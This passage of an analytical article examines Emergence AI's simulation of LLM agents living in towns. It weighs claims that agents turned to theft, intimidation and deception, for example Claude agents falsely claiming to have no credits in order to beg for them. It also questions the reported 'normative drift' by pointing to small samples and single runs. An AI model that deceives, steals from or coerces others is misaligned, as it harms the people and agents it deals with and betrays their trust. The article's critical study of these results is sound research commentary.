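| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |

The two models that cooperated most in the stories broke the rules least in their own towns. With only four models, though, this split would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-5 mini's agents also did too little to stay alive, and all died within seven days. Affonso's games for points would have given a worse forecast, because GPT-5 mini cooperated far less in them than Gemini 3 Flash.

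The mixed town attracted the most attention. In May 2026, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reported that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they lived with agents built on other models. The company calls this "normative drift" and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from its neighbours. Desmarais repeated the finding in the Euronews article *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*.

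By the paper's counts, the effect was small. The mixed town had two Claude agents, which committed 3 of its 237 violations. One agent committed all three, two thefts and what appears to be a punch. If the ten agents in the Claude town were equally active, they took about five times as many actions as these two, and three unrelated violations would have a one in 216 chance of all falling in the mixed town. But one agent's three violations may well have been related, for example through a single quarrel. They also do not show that the agent learned from its neighbours, since it could have stolen because it was short of credits.

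Grok changed much more than Claude, with its rate of violations falling by about 90 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained it. Grok may also have committed more violations in the all-Grok town because each attack provoked an agent that was just as ready to retaliate. Agents running the same model also varied a great deal. The mixed town's three Gemini agents broke the rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent of their actions, a wider spread than any model's change between towns. With so few agents per model, one unusual agent could create or hide an effect.

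Claude agents had a lower rate of confirmed deception in the mixed town than among themselves. Fortune (2026) described the all-Claude town as the most socially stable of the five, but it also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. At the same rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four such cases, but none of that town's 12 confirmed deceptions came from them.

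All these figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI ran each version several times and says that the broad outcomes were consistent while the numbers varied. The company built and is promoting the platform, so it has an interest in the results. Its website lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper lists 237, so the two may count different acts or describe different runs. The company does not present the findings as causal claims about the models, and it has released the logs for others to check. To test whether neighbours change an agent's behaviour, researchers would need to run many towns, changing only the neighbours, and record their forecasts beforehand.
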